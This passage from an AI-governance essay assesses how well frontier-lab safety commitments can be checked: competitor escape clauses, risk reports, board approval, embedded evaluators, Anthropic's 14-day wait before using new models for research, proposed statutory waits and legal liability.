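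A clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards because of what a competitor has done is also easy to abuse if the company itself judges the evidence, decides how far to weaken them, and never has to restore them. A stricter clause would require an outside body to confirm what the competitor had done. It would specify the weaker safeguards, expire after perhaps six months, and leave all testing and reporting in place. An evaluator with staff inside several companies could confirm a competitor's position without revealing the competitor's technical secrets.

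Karnofsky reports that many people expect the use of an escape clause to cause useful public alarm. He doubts this, and thinks that when the evidence of danger is unclear, other developers would mainly learn that they could drop an inconvenient promise without alarming anyone. Nobody has tested either view, because Anthropic removed its clause without ever publicly using it.

### Who can check, and who can overrule them?

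| Device | What it can verify | Who can still overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Published risk reports | Whether the company's stated reasons are consistent over time | The company, which writes and redacts them |
| Outside review of those reports | Whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions | The company, which chooses the reviewers and need not follow their advice |
| Board approval | That the directors knew about a risk and accepted it | The same directors, who can approve a weaker policy |
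| Embedded evaluators | Whether staff follow the promised practices day by day | Management, which grants the access and makes the decisions |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Whether staff used a new model for research too early | Anthropic, which decides which models count and can end the experiment |

Risk reports cover some models that the public cannot use, and GovAI knows of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The reports also create some internal pressure. Karnofsky found that when staff wanted to weaken a safeguard described in an earlier report, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. But a company can publish a report that calls the risk unacceptable and release the model anyway. GovAI doubts that this would cause the same public reaction as a pause.

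Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors, must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on the argument that the model adds little to the risk from competitors. This means that people who don't run the company from day to day review the argument most open to abuse. But they learn about the risk mainly from the company, and the board also approves changes to the policy.

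Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them, and by late November it had begun working with some. Their job is to check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. They could have answered several questions that people without that access could not, such as when staff first used a new model or whether every product had working classifiers.

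Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The comparison also shows their main weakness, since regulators with the legal power to intervene did not consistently act on what bank examiners found. The evaluators' role, as Amodei describes it, is to verify, report and help assess, but not to stop a training run. Their independence will also be hard to protect. Karnofsky points out that many Anthropic employees have friends in the organisations that could review the company, and may become major donors to those organisations. A reviewer paid from public funds or by an industry-wide levy would have less to lose by being critical.

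An evaluator can check a few promises with almost no judgement. For example, computer logs can show whether staff used a new model for research within 14 days. Gan makes a similar point about rules for slowing AI down. Checking a pause means checking that no computers train or improve models, while checking a ceiling on danger means estimating the danger. But promises that are easy to verify can still be weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins fully improving itself. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and Häggström finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

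Amodei wants the law to require much longer waits. He proposes 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Over six model generations, this would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The actual delay would be shorter, because work could continue with the previous model. Anthropic's own wait may also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), but this is not yet a trigger because the increase has no date or condition.

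The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is consistent with the fact that a company waiting alone loses ground to its rivals for the whole period, while a law would make all of them wait. Amodei's other proposals for legislation would similarly require things Anthropic now does by choice, including risk assessments and embedded evaluators, so its managers could not cancel them.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough. A court can make a company pay for a stolen model or a hacked hospital, but if the potential loss already exceeds everything the company owns, being more careless gives it nothing more to lose. For dangers that large, Amodei adds a promise. He believes that AI can be built safely, but writes that "if we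 ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is the most severe consequence in any promise Anthropic has made, but this promise has no indicator or threshold, and nobody outside the company decides when it applies.
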